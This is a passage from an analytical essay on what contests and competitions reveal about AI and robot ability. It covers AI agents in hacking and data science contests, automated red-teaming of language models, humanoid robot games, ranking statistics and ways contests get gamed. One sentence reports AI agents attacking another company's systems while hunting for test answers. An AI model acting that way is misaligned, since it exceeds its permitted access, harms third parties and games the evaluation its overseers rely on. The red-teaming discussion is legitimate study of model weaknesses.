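An earlier paper, *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges* (2024), estimated that GPT-4 would have placed 135th of 1,176 teams in a 2023 hacking contest. But the contest was already over when the model was tested, so solutions might have been available online.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing agents on 17 new tasks during a 24-hour university contest. The study combined four agents with three of Anthropic's Claude models and compared the resulting 12 AI "teams" with the top ten human teams. The table shows how many tasks each combination solved.

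| Agent | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent, built for hacking contests | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent, built for hacking contests | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The commercial agent scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points with Sonnet 4.5, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100 in model use. With Haiku 3.5, an older and smaller model, the same agent scored 1,100 points.

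The researchers conclude that the model limits how many tasks an agent can solve. With Haiku, even the best agents solved only three. But with a good model, the choice of agent mattered about as much. Sonnet 4.5 solved three tasks with the Cybench agent and 12 with a stronger one. The two weaker agents gave the model a limited set of special tools, while the stronger ones let it run ordinary commands and install whatever it needed.

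Second place does not mean that the agent was better than human experts, since this was a university contest and 17 of the 41 participants in the study had never entered one before. The participants could also use the same Claude models through a chat assistant, so the comparison was not strictly between AI and people. Some used the assistant badly, often pasting in a whole task and asking for the answer. Conditions also differed slightly, since the researchers ran the agents separately and allowed them up to three attempts at each task.

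The commercial agent's developers went back to the five tasks it had failed and gave it occasional hints or fixed technical obstacles. With this help it solved two of them, which raised its score to 5,700 points, enough to have won the contest. In one task, the agent had used up its budget trying to open a program that needed a screen on a computer without one. A person then told it to study the code instead. However, the developers already knew which tasks the agent had failed, and no human team had a similar second chance.

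### AI among data scientists

AI agents working without human guidance fell short of the leading teams in AgentDS, a ten-day data science contest in October 2025. The 29 teams worked on 17 problems from six industries, such as predicting hospital readmissions or detecting insurance fraud, and could use any AI tools they wanted. In *AgentDS Technical Report*, Luo, Du and colleagues (2026) later ran eight agents on their own and calculated where each would have ranked. The best would have placed 9th and the worst 14th.

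The time limits favoured the human teams. The three AI systems that could run code and improve their answers had ten minutes per problem, while the teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions per problem. The other five had to write a complete program in one attempt. The organisers also designed the problems so that standard methods would do badly, for instance by putting essential information in photographs. The AI systems mostly used standard methods and ignored much of this material.

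The scoring favoured the AI systems. On each problem, a team's score was

q = (n + 1 − r) / n

where n is the number of teams that submitted an answer and r is the team's rank among them. A team that skipped a problem scored zero. The organisers averaged the scores within each industry and then across the six industries. A team that won every problem in one industry and skipped the rest would therefore score only 0.167. The median team scored 0.156, so many teams had probably skipped a lot of problems. GPT-4o, an old model that came last among the AI systems, beat that median with 0.183.

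The best team scored 0.860, and the best AI system scored 0.510, even though it used a model released after the contest. Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together do better than either alone. Their results support the comparison with AI alone, at least under a ten-minute limit. They did not test teams working without AI, so they cannot say how much AI helped the winners.

### Opponents, crowds and new tasks

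Of all these results, KataGo's defeats depended most clearly on having an opponent whose only aim was to beat it. Many enthusiasts and professionals had practiced against the program since 2019, playing normally, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before.

A program discovered the ring trick and people learned it afterwards, so the opponent does not have to be human. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports a similar result for language models, where an automated attacker did substantially better than human participants on scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming contest. Laboratories can run such attackers privately and repeat the test on every new model, which makes this almost as convenient as a benchmark. People may still find weaknesses that an automated attacker does not look for, as customers did when they misled AI agents running small shops.

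Red-teaming contests combine opposition with a crowd. If each person has a chance p of finding a certain weakness, and n people search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P(found) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each tester has a 1% chance of finding a weakness, 217 people testing independently have an 89% chance of finding it. Real crowds do worse because people tend to try the same ideas. The same reasoning applies to elicitation, where a crowd is more likely to include someone with a set-up that works, as CAI's did at Cyber Apocalypse.

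Tang and colleagues and the AgentDS researchers ran the agents themselves on tasks that no opponent altered, so their results needed neither an opponent nor a crowd of AI builders. New tasks ruled out memorised answers at the university contest, and the human teams gave a standard for comparison. A benchmark with secret tasks could do the same if its designers also paid skilled people to attempt them. Contests get that human comparison for less money, since thousands of people will spend a weekend on hacking puzzles for fun.

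## What do the robot games and races of 2025 and 2026 measure?

The second World Humanoid Robot Games took place in Beijing from 22 to 26 August 2026, with 2,056 robots and 666 teams from 16 countries. Three robots ran 100 metres in under 9.58 seconds, Usain Bolt's world record. *The Best Robot Fails From the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games* (Novak, 2026) collects failures from the event, including a robot that hit an obstacle at the end of a 100-metre race and caught fire. A weightlifting robot lost its balance and fell onto the judges' table, according to Open Magazine's *It came for the gold, found the judges instead* (2026).

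The same games could produce both the records and the accidents because each event rewards some abilities but not others. The meaning of a result depends on what the organisers timed or scored and how much people helped the robots.

### The clock stopped before the robots did

The three fast robots came from different teams, but all were Tiangong robots, designed by the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics. They finished in 9.39, 9.34 and 9.32 seconds in the preliminary round, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026). Honor's Lightning, a rival model, later ran 8.94 seconds, and the Tiangong Ultra won the final in 8.64. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that every track event except the obstacle races required full autonomy, so nobody steered the robots.

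The sprint result covered only what happened before the finish line. The organising committee's rule book for the first games, *2025世界人形机器人运动会比赛规则（第一批）* (2025), required officials to record the time when a robot's torso reached the line and set no sprint penalty for anything afterwards. In the 2026 final, several robots, including the winner, crashed into a padded barrier beyond the line. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) describes staff spraying fallen machines with fire extinguishers and carrying almost all the runners away on stretchers.

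The venue may have been partly to blame. The straight on the 2025 track was 110.43 metres long, which left at most about 10 metres for stopping before the bend. If the 2026 track was similar, a robot moving at the winner's average speed of 11.6 metres per second would have needed a deceleration of

a = v² / (2d) = 11.6² / (2 × 10.4) ≈ 6.5 m/s²

Here v is the robot's speed and d is the stopping distance. This deceleration is about two-thirds of the acceleration due to gravity, roughly that of a car braking hard. Still, a team that ran a tenth of a second slower in exchange for better brakes would not have improved its ranking.

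In weightlifting, stability was part of the task. A video caption in *Robots just held their own (very chaotic) athletic games* (McAllen, 2026) describes a valid lift as one in which the robot holds the barbell steady overhead. The judge counted the attempt that ended at the table as a failure.

### How much changed in a year

Most of the figures below come from People's Daily Online's *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026). The half marathons were separate events, held in Beijing each April.

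| Event | Best in 2025 | Best in 2026 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 2.5 times as fast |
| 400 metres | 1 min 28.03 s | 38.15 s | 2.3 times as fast |
| 1,500 metres | 6 min 34.40 s | 2 min 21.64 s | 2.8 times as fast |
| Half marathon | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 50 min 26 s | 3.2 times as fast |
| Standing high jump | 0.96 m | 3.40 m | 3.5 times as high |
| Standing long jump | 1.25 m | 4.83 m | 3.9 times as far |

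The winning time for the 100 metres in 2025 was probably adjusted. Teams could choose remote control or autonomy, and the organisers multiplied autonomous times by 0.8. Science and Technology Daily's *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing* (2025) reports that two remote-controlled robots finished in 22.08 and 24.53 seconds, and that this rule gave the gold to an autonomous Tiangong robot with 21.50. Tiangong would have won without the rule if 21.50 were its measured time, so it probably finished in 21.50 / 0.8 = 26.9 seconds. In that case, the fastest robot of 2025 was remote-controlled, and Tiangong became about three times as fast in a year.

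A human driver was also an advantage over longer distances. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, won the 1,500 metres in 2025 with a robot that averaged 3.8 metres per second. Its founder told Yicai Global that the company had used remote control to get the most out of the robot (*Unitree, Beijing Android Center Shine at First 'Robot Olympics'*). In 2026 the organisers required autonomy over this distance, and the winner averaged 10.6 metres per second. Stronger motors alone cannot explain the increase, because running that fast round bends without a driver also requires good perception and balance control.

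The obstacle races are harder to interpret because teams could still use remote control in 2026. Yang (2026) reports in *机器人“全自主”奔跑！世界人形机器人运动会再升级* that the organisers stopped adjusting results for it. A winning time therefore does not show whether the robot or a person navigated the course.

The robots also varied less than the number of teams suggests. Three of the four teams in the 400-metre final used Honor's Lightning, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026), and they finished within 0.7 seconds of one another. The 2025 rules let teams buy or rent their robots. If many did so again, much of the credit for a good time belongs to the manufacturer.

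The jumping records measure a robot's best performance. In 2025 each robot had three attempts and kept the best one, so a robot that landed only half its jumps still had a 1 − 0.5³ = 88% chance of getting a result. Unlike the sprint, the high jump rewarded control afterwards, because a jump counted only if the robot landed steadily inside the marked area.

### Longer races on roads and stairs

Only six of the 21 robots that started Beijing's first humanoid half marathon in April 2025 finished, according to *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (Mukherjee, 2026). Teams could change batteries during the race, and the winner, Tiangong Ultra, needed three changes.

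The finishing rate says more about reliability than the winning time does. Suppose that a robot has the same chance q of completing each kilometre. Its chance of completing the half marathon is then

P(finish) = q^21.1

If six of 21 robots finish a half-marathon, a robot's chance of completing any given kilometre (q) is about 94%. At that rate, it would complete a 100-metre race more than 99% of the time, so a sprint would rarely reveal the problem. Long races are even more informative than this calculation suggests, because faults become more likely as motors heat up and batteries run down.

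More than 100 teams entered the second half marathon on 19 April 2026. Lightning robots took the first three places, and the winning time of 50 minutes 26 seconds was almost seven minutes faster than the human record. Beijing Municipal Government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026) reports that 38% of teams used autonomous navigation. The organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, according to qisuen.cn's *2026亦庄半马,中国人形机器人,跑赢了全人类!*, so a remote-controlled robot would have had to finish in about 42 minutes to win. All three medallists ran autonomously. Their times don't show how many of the other robots finished.

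On 2 November 2026, about 90 teams entered robots in a race up the uneven, centuries-old stone steps of Mount Tai, a sacred mountain in eastern China. The main course was 3.9 km long, with more than 3,100 steps and about 600 metres of ascent. Some robots raced for time, while others carried eggs or watermelons to the top. A four-legged robot from a Unitree subsidiary won its speed race in 43 minutes 41 seconds. The fastest humanoid took 27 minutes 26 seconds on a shorter course, according to *Robots race up China's sacred Mount Tai carrying eggs and watermelons* (2026).

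Engineers could help robots during the climb, so a finishing time means much less without a count of repairs. CBS News' *Robots strut their stuff, race up sacred China mountain* (2026) describes engineers rushing to repair a humanoid that had collapsed on the path, and another humanoid falling down a flight of stairs.

*Robots tackle Mount Taishan in climbing competition, showcasing powerful capabilities* (Zhang, 2026) reports a claim by UNIUBI AI, a Hangzhou company, that its four-legged robot climbed the race route autonomously in 35 minutes 47 seconds during testing. A different robot won the four-legged speed race with a time almost eight minutes slower. The company's robot may have entered another category, or conditions may have differed on race day, but only the slower time comes from a race that rivals and officials could watch.

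### Chores, hotel work and firefighting

The 2026 games included 21 events based on jobs. In a hotel event, robots had 30 minutes to move luggage, restock rooms and make beds. Judges counted completed tasks and collisions and considered how smoothly the robots worked. In a restaurant event, a robot lost points if it set a microwave timer more than a minute off the requested five minutes.

The household event had the clearest rule about human help. Tao (2026), in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium*, describes 38 teams competing for 300 points by tidying a living room, folding clothes and doing laundry. Partway through, a voice told the robot to fetch a parcel and then resume its chore. If a person intervened even once, the organisers treated the whole run as remote-controlled and halved its score. A robot that earned 240 points with one human correction would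 score 120, the same as a robot that earned 120 without help. These robots would be useful in very different ways, so the final score should be reported with a record of interventions.

This penalty was stricter than the one in 2025, when the organisers multiplied autonomous scores in the workplace events by 1.5. A remote-controlled run was worth two-thirds as much as an equally successful autonomous run in 2025, and half as much in 2026. Scores from the two years are not comparable unless these weights are removed.

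Unlike the sprint rules, the 2025 rules for a hotel-cleaning event took away all credit for the rubbish a robot had cleared if it failed to return to its starting area. A robot that did most of the work and then broke down therefore earned little.

The firefighting event took place at a real fire station, where each robot had 30 minutes to identify two hazardous substances, close three valves and put out a fire. Sun (2026), in *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG*, reports that the organisers randomly chose the valves and the locations of the substances. Only three of the 12 teams that competed that day completed every task, according to Ifeng's *第二届世界人形机器人运动会模拟消防救援比赛* (2026). Rain and changing light interfered with the robots' vision and handling. One successful robot needed two attempts to aim the extinguisher and was much slower than a human firefighter.

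Some firefighting teams also steered their robots through virtual-reality headsets during the task, so the three successes in 12 attempts reflect the combined performance of robots and operators. Robots alone could succeed less often, which matters because a robot might lose its radio link in a burning building.

### A home the robot has not seen

RoboCup also has a league for household robots, RoboCup@Home. Raphael Memmesheimer, whose teams have won it five times, describes the conditions in Robohub's *Competing in RoboCup@Home and winning the 2026 best paper award* (2026). Teams have two days to prepare their robots to work autonomously in an unfamiliar model apartment. The robots may have to recognise up to 50 new objects, because the organisers buy groceries from local shops. In one standard test, a computer program generates the commands, so teams know what kinds to expect but not the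 exact ones.

These conditions exposed a weakness that a smaller test would have missed. Some vision systems can find an object from a written description without special training. Memmesheimer's team found that these systems worked well with five to ten kinds of object but had trouble telling all 50 apart, especially similar items such as drinks. The team instead built a method that labels about 60% of its training images automatically, so its robot can learn the local objects in time.

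Memmesheimer values the league because researchers otherwise tend to tune a method on a fixed data set and rely on the "proof by video" that Behnke criticised. Memmesheimer has won the league five times and so has reason to favour it, but the unfamiliar apartment and the shopping trip make it a good test.

### Why a series says more than one contest

Amazon ran a yearly contest for warehouse robots from 2015 to 2017. In the first, the Amazon Picking Challenge, robots had 20 minutes to take 12 listed items from a shelf. The winner, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten. Shiny and transparent packaging caused problems for the cameras, and suction grippers could not hold items such as a wire-mesh pencil cup. In 2016 Amazon filled the shelves more tightly and also required robots to put items away. In 2017 teams first saw about half of the items less than an hour before their run.

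The ten picks in 2015 might have reflected luck or a convenient set of items. The series was more informative because the 2016 winner, from Delft University of Technology, picked about 100 items an hour from more crowded shelves, while the first winner picked 30. When a task gets harder and results still improve, easier conditions cannot explain the improvement. The same argument applies to the 1,500-metre race, in which the 2026 robots were faster even though they could no longer use remote control. If results had fallen instead, it would have been unclear whether the robots were worse or the task was harder.

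Football results are poor evidence of progress over time. Euronews' *Robots sprint and play football at first world games in Beijing* (2025) reports that a team from Tsinghua University won the five-a-side final 1–0. The same score in 2026 could mean much better or much worse play, because both sides change from year to year. Football tests perception, teamwork and balance together, but measuring improvement would require matches against last year's robots.

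Organisers of a series can therefore compare years only if they keep the task the same, but then teams will prepare for that exact task. RoboCup@Home offers a partial solution because it takes some of its objects from a public collection and others from local shops. Results on objects from the collection could show progress from year to year, and the gap between results on the two groups could show how much performance depends on preparation.

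### Spectacle or evidence of reliability?

One view is that such games are a public spectacle that rewards narrow speed, which describes the sprints and jumps best. Jonathan Hurst, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told AP that true progress means robots working for hours in warehouses and factories and creating economic value. The organisers also have an interest in impressive numbers. Beijing's city government co-hosts the games, and Yang reports that it invited factories and hotels to watch in the hope that they would place orders.

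The other view is that games are an easy and trustworthy way to measure reliability. The half marathon of 2025 and the firefighting event support it, because the organisers set a long task and reporters counted how many robots completed it. So does the relay at the 2026 games, which only one team finished, according to People's Daily Online. Tang Jian, chief technology officer of the centre that built Tiangong, gave current humanoids 60 points out of 100 in Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026), and said the missing 40 depend on stable operation over long periods.

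Mount Tai falls between the two. Its uneven steps are a realistic test of balance, but repairs along the way make the times hard to interpret. The public gets this evidence cheaply, but the teams pay for the broken robots.

The second view holds only if organisers publish failures as carefully as records, and if nobody secretly steers a robot. A video of a crash shows that a fault can happen, and a record shows the best a robot has done. To estimate how often a robot works, a buyer would need a list of every attempt, including who controlled the robot and each time a person touched it.

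## How much does a ranking from a few runs prove?

Many field competitions give each system only one or two runs, which is weak evidence of reliability even if every attempt is reported. One success is enough to show that a task is possible. Three teams completed the disaster course in 2015, so robots of that time could do it. One run can also show that a fault exists, as the collision between MIT's and Cornell's cars did. Estimating how often a system fails, or telling two good systems apart, takes far more runs.

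### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose that a robot completes n runs without a failure. If the runs are independent and each has a probability f of failing, the chance of such a streak is (1 − f)^n. A high failure rate would make the streak unlikely, so statisticians usually rule out any value of f that would produce it less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out is the one for which

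(1 − f)^n = 0.05

and solving for f gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A robot that completes ten runs without failing could still have a failure rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, because 0.05^(1/10) is about 0.74.

| Clean runs in a row | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

The 26% figure is an upper limit. A robot with ten clean runs may fail far less often, but ten runs are too few to show it. To show a failure rate below 1%, a team needs 299 clean runs, or 473 runs if one of them fails. At an hour per run, 299 runs would take more than 12 days without a break. Software can be tested faster because many copies of a program can run at once, which is how OpenAI Five could play thousands of games in a few days.

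The formula also assumes that the runs are alike, but contest runs rarely are, because teams repair their robots and change their plans between them. Even 299 runs without a failure on one staircase would be weak evidence of how the robot would handle a different one.

Comparing two robots is harder still. Suppose one completes a course 90% of the time and the other 80%, and each gets one run. Only the better robot finishes in 18% of such contests, and only the worse one finishes in 8%. In the other 74%, both finish or both fail, and something else has to decide the ranking. A standard statistical test would need about 200 runs per robot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

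### When only the better run counts

Some organisers give teams two runs and count the better one, as DARPA did in 2015. This protects teams from one unlucky run, but it makes unreliable systems look better.

The same rule applied in the 2022 final of the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a contest for robots that let a person see, feel and act in a distant place. *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (2024) explains that judges operated the robots after about an hour's training from the team. Scores therefore depended partly on the judge. The organisers estimated the judges' skill from the semifinals and assigned two to each team so that average skill was roughly equal across teams. They also thought some variation was useful, because it pushed teams to build controls that different people could learn.

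However, when only the better run counts, a team with one excellent judge and one weak one is more likely to score high than a team with two average judges. Also, only the top 12 of the 16 teams that ran on the first day advanced, so four teams never got a second run. One of the four was iCub, whose walking robot hit a pillar and fell. Nobody can tell from that one run whether the robot would fall in half its runs or in one out of fifty.

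### A tie for first place underground

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a three-year competition for robots that explore tunnels and caves, ended with a tie. Eight teams reached the final, held in September 2021 in the Louisville Mega Cavern in Kentucky. Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues describe the rules of the deciding round in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*. Each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, such as backpacks, phones and mannequins representing survivors. Teams earned a point for each report that named the right kind of object and placed it within 5 metres of its true position. Only one person on each team could communicate with the robots.

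CERBERUS, an international group of universities and companies, and CSIRO Data61, led by Australia's national science agency, both scored 23 points. CERBERUS won the $2 million first prize on a tie-break because it had scored its last point earlier, and CSIRO received $1 million. In *How team CSIRO's Data61 won silver at the robot olympics* (Donnellan, 2021), CSIRO's team leader, Navinda Kottege, put the margin at less than 46 seconds. *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023) cites the organisers' own analysis, by Chung and others, that CSIRO was one minute, one centimetre or one extra report away from winning.

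CSIRO scored its last point with 25 seconds left, after one of its robots drove close enough to a fallen robot to collect its data. Its robots had also detected four objects that the team never reported. One detection reached the base station too late, and the operator was too busy to work out the positions of the other three, a gas source and two phones. Reporting any one of the four could have won CSIRO the contest. The order of the top two teams therefore depended on small accidents. CERBERUS may have had near misses of its own, so this does not show that the wrong team won.

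The ranking also depended on the choice of rule. According to *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021), by another competing team, the distance that robots travelled could also serve as a tie-breaker. Kottege told Donnellan that CSIRO had made the single most accurate report and produced the only map with 0% deviation from DARPA's own. Neither counted towards the score. Kottege had an obvious interest in mentioning these results, but a rescue crew might well prefer a better map to a 46-second lead.

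Even the gap to third place is weak evidence of a difference in ability. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) reports that Team MARBLE, led by the University of Colorado, scored 18 points. Suppose two equally good teams each have an even chance of finding each of the 40 objects, and every find is independent. They would finish five or more points apart in about 31% of contests, and 15 or more points apart in only about one in a thousand.

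This model is crude. A robot that falls early misses everything further along its route, so real finds come in clusters. This makes large gaps between equally good teams more common. Objects that every team finds, or that no team finds, make such gaps less common.

The challenge had a different winner at each of its three main events. Carnegie Mellon University reports that its team, Explorer, decisively won the first, held in mine tunnels in 2019. CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, won the second, held in an unfinished power plant in 2020, but came fifth in the final. Luck may explain the changes, but the sites also differed and the teams rebuilt much of their equipment between events, so the results don't show how much was luck.

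CoSTAR's 2020 score also came from selected runs. The team found 25 objects in four runs, according to *NeBula* (2021), and received a score of 16.

### Recalculating the winner

Nobody can rerun the Subterranean final with the objects in different places. Researchers can do something similar with contests in medical image analysis, because organisers keep each algorithm's result on every image. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 150 such competitions held up to the end of 2016. These contained 549 tasks, with a median of only 20 test cases per task.

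They then recalculated the rankings for 56 tasks from 2015. In these tasks, algorithms had to outline structures such as organs in medical images, and the organisers compared the results with outlines drawn by people. The most common measure of agreement is the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here A is the region the algorithm marked, B is the region the person marked, and A ∩ B is their overlap. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no overlap.

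Another common measure, the Hausdorff distance, is the greatest distance from any point on one outline to the nearest point on the other. A single stray point can make this score much worse, so some organisers use a version that ignores the largest 5% of distances. In one task, switching to this version moved an algorithm from last of ten to first.

To test how much the rankings depended on the choice of images, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples from each task's test cases, with repeats allowed. On average, a sample contained about 63% of the original cases. They also compared rankings based on different people's outlines.

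| Measure | Tasks in which the winner stayed first | Pairs of people whose outlines led to different rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Dice coefficient | 21% | 15% |
| Hausdorff distance | 11% | 46% |
| Hausdorff distance without the largest 5% | 9% | 62% |

The first column is the stronger evidence, though the test was strict if a winner had to stay first in all 1,000 samples. Sometimes a much smaller change was enough to alter who won. In one task, leaving out a single image could have put any of two-thirds of the losing teams first, depending on the image.

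The evidence about people's outlines is weaker because it covers only 13 pairs, ten of them from one task, and because a different ranking does not always mean a different winner.

Maier-Hein and colleagues also found that rankings were more stable when organisers averaged each algorithm's scores and then ranked the averages than when they ranked the algorithms on each image and then combined the ranks. The AgentDS data science contest used ranks on each problem, which may have made its order less stable. However, its problems used different kinds of scores, which organisers cannot average directly.

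Few organisers checked any of this at the time. Only 6% of the 549 tasks came with information about statistical tests. Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* that the analysis of uncertain results had received almost no attention, and they released free software for it. A later paper, *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, repeats the warning that an algorithm may win by chance. It also mentions three competitions whose organisers had unknowingly combined two versions of the same measure in their rankings.

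Organisers of field competitions could use similar methods, but would learn less from them. They could resample the 40 objects in the Subterranean final to see how often CERBERUS stayed ahead of CSIRO. This would show how much the result depended on the choice of objects, but they would need more runs to learn how often a robot would fall on repeated attempts.

### Contests designed as experiments

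Some roboticists have tried to make competitions produce better data. Amigoni's *Using Competitions and Simulations for Robotics Experiments* cites a 2011 article by Monica Anderson and others, *Recasting Robotics Challenges as Experiments*, as an example. Amigoni points out that an experiment usually isolates one or a few abilities and should be repeatable. A competition tests a whole robot in conditions that are hard to reproduce.

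Amigoni therefore matches contests to types of experiment. One of RoboCup's football leagues mostly shows that a system can be built. The DARPA Robotics Challenge could serve as a field experiment, which measures performance outside the laboratory. RoCKIn, a European project, came closer to comparing different solutions to the same problem. None of the contests was a controlled experiment, in which researchers change one factor and hold the others steady.

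RoCKIn combined task tests, in which a robot had to do a complete job, with functionality tests, which measured a single ability, such as recognising objects. Behnke had recommended a similar approach in 2006. If a robot recognises parts well in the functionality test but fails to deliver them in the task test, its builders have reason to look first at its navigation or its grip. The problem could still be recognition, because a camera that works well on a stationary robot may do worse on a moving one.

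Bischoff, Friedrich and colleagues (2017), in *RoCKIn@Work*, describe the project's industrial contest, in which robots fetched and assembled parts in a model factory. Several features made it more like an experiment:

- Teams had to repeat each task several times.
- The whole factory fitted on one pallet, and people could assemble it with a single Allen key, so organisers could set up the same test elsewhere.
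- A motion-capture system, which tracks movement with cameras, recorded where the robot and its parts really were.
- Each team received a USB stick just before a run and had to return it afterwards with the robot's own data.

The organisers analysed the robots' data after the event and used it to produce public data sets, but they did not use it for scoring. Most teams had never logged data at a competition, so RoCKIn ran training camps beforehand. Afterwards, most of them logged it correctly.

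The scoring also made it easy to see how much of the job a robot had done, which a weighted total can hide. A robot's class was the number of required steps it completed. Penalties for mistakes such as bumping into equipment affected its rank only within that class, and time broke any remaining ties. A robot that did something forbidden, such as hitting a person, was put in the lowest class. The drawback was that completing one extra step outweighed any number of bumps.

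RoboCup's rescue league made its tests repeatable in another way, by building its arenas partly from standard test equipment, such as ramps and uneven floors, developed with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A laboratory can build the same obstacles and repeat a test many times before or after the contest.

Researchers can also later turn a contest's task into an experiment. Every team in the Subterranean final had a human operator, so the results could not show how much the operator helped. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) adapted the task and ran 16 missions with CSIRO's system, some with an operator and some without. With an operator, the robots found more objects, covered more ground and went longer between safety-related events. In routine conditions, scores were about the same with or without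 an operator.

This is better evidence about operators than a ranking of eight teams that differed in almost everything. It is still a small study of one system, conducted by a group that included many of the system's builders.

### Why a score does not reveal a cause

The scores from the Subterranean final also leave out much of why a team did well or badly. CSIRO scored 7 and 8 points in two preliminary rounds, then 23 in the final round. The preliminary rounds lasted only 30 minutes, and the team was trying to learn about the course without risking its robots. But Kottege and colleagues also describe in detail more specific problems that appeared in the robots' logs.

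In the first round, a four-legged robot went out of radio contact and fell on railway tracks within ten minutes. The operator learned this only late in the run, when another robot came close enough to collect its data. The team also found a faulty radio at the base station. The ground robots had tried to send 188 object sightings, of which only 13 were real. About a quarter of the false ones were parts of the robot misidentified as objects in its own camera images. The team replaced the radio and corrected the camera error before the next round.

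A second four-legged robot fell on the same tracks the following day. In the final round, the operator steered the robots' search away from that area. One robot then lost contact while it climbed a flight of stairs, explored a railway platform and came down on the other side, and it returned with its data. The improvement from 8 points to 23 therefore came partly from the extra time and partly from lessons from earlier runs, which spectators could not have learned from the scoreboard. Because of those lessons, the three runs were not independent, so averaging them would not give a sensible estimate of the team's ability.

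Without such telemetry, an outage can look like weak ability. This happened in the AI Cyber Challenge, where teams chose which records to upload. RoCKIn's compulsory logs avoid this problem if organisers also check that the logs are complete. A robot also needs to store the data on board, because the most informative failures may happen when it is out of contact.

Logs do not always reveal the cause, as Carnegie Mellon's team learned from H1ghlander's engine trouble in 2005.

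## How have competitions been gamed?

A well-run event with many runs can still mislead if entrants find a way to score without the ability the organisers want to test. Some of this gaming is ordinary engineering within the rules. At the other extreme, AI agents attacked another company's systems in July 2026 while looking for the answers to a test.

### Robots that skipped the rough ground

At the 2015 Robotics Challenge, a robot earned one point for either crossing tilted cinder blocks or getting past light debris on a flat floor. Robots with wheels or tracks, including KAIST's winning robot, chose the debris. Atkeson and colleagues report that every two-legged robot that got that far chose the blocks. Their own robot's feet tended to jam when it shuffled through debris, and picking up the debris took too long.

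Three of the robots that avoided the blocks also did not climb the stairs, including NimbRo's, which came fourth. This surprised Atkeson and colleagues because engineers had originally promoted tracked and four-legged designs as better than two-legged ones on rough ground.

Nobody cheated. DARPA openly let teams choose their task, everyone could see what each robot did, and picking the task that suits your machine is good engineering. Teams could have gone further by using larger feet, which might have made the course easier. The only practical limit on foot size was the size of a cinder block, and no robot had feet that big.

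However, the choice weakens two conclusions. The success of robots on wheels shows that wheels work well on flat floors with a little light debris, but not that they would work in a collapsed building, a question Atkeson and colleagues leave open. The lower fall rate of robots with a stable stance may also be partly due to easier ground, since many of them avoided the blocks that the two-legged robots had to cross.

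DARPA could have closed this gap by requiring both tasks or by choosing one at random on the day. It never added such a rule because it held no further Robotics Challenge.

### Playing to the judge

The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest that began in 1991, rewarded programs for seeming human. It was a version of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a program and tries to tell which is which. Hernández-Orallo points out that Turing introduced the game as a philosophical device for answering objections to machine intelligence, and that people later mistook it for a practical test.

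A program could do well in the Loebner Prize, a contest in which chatbots tried to pass as human, by hiding what it didn't know. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber made this criticism in 1994, arguing that the prize encouraged tricks for fooling judges and did little for research.

At a similar event at the Royal Society in London in 2014, the most successful program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave judges a reason to forgive its clumsy English and gaps in knowledge. It convinced about a third of the judges that it was human, and the organisers announced that a computer had passed the Turing test. Hernández-Orallo called the publicity "preposterous" because the results were not significantly different from earlier ones at the Loebner Prize, or even from those of the chatbot ELIZA about fifty years before.

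The program's makers hid nothing from the public and broke no rule. Organisers could remove this excuse by requiring every program to play an adult fluent in the judge's language. But programmers will have a reason to look for another excuse as long as the goal is to fool the judge.

### Tests that gave away their answers

Competitors can't charm a computer that checks each answer against a key, but the test data can reveal the key. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) describe several such leaks in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. They work for Kaggle, which hosts data science contests, and draw on more than a decade of contests in which teams had to predict answers the organisers kept hidden.

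| Contest | What gave the answers away |
|---|---|
| SETI Breakthrough Listen (2021): find artificial "alien" signals in radio telescope data | The organisers processed the files one class at a time and did not reset their timestamps |
| The same contest | The artificial signals used 16-bit numbers and the real background used 32-bit ones, which slightly changed the averages |
| TalkingData (2018): detect fraud in advertising | Where several events had the same timestamp, the positive cases came after the negative ones |
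| Predict AI Model Runtime (2023): rank running times | The organisers shuffled two of the five data sets with the same random seed, so the order of one gave clues to the other |
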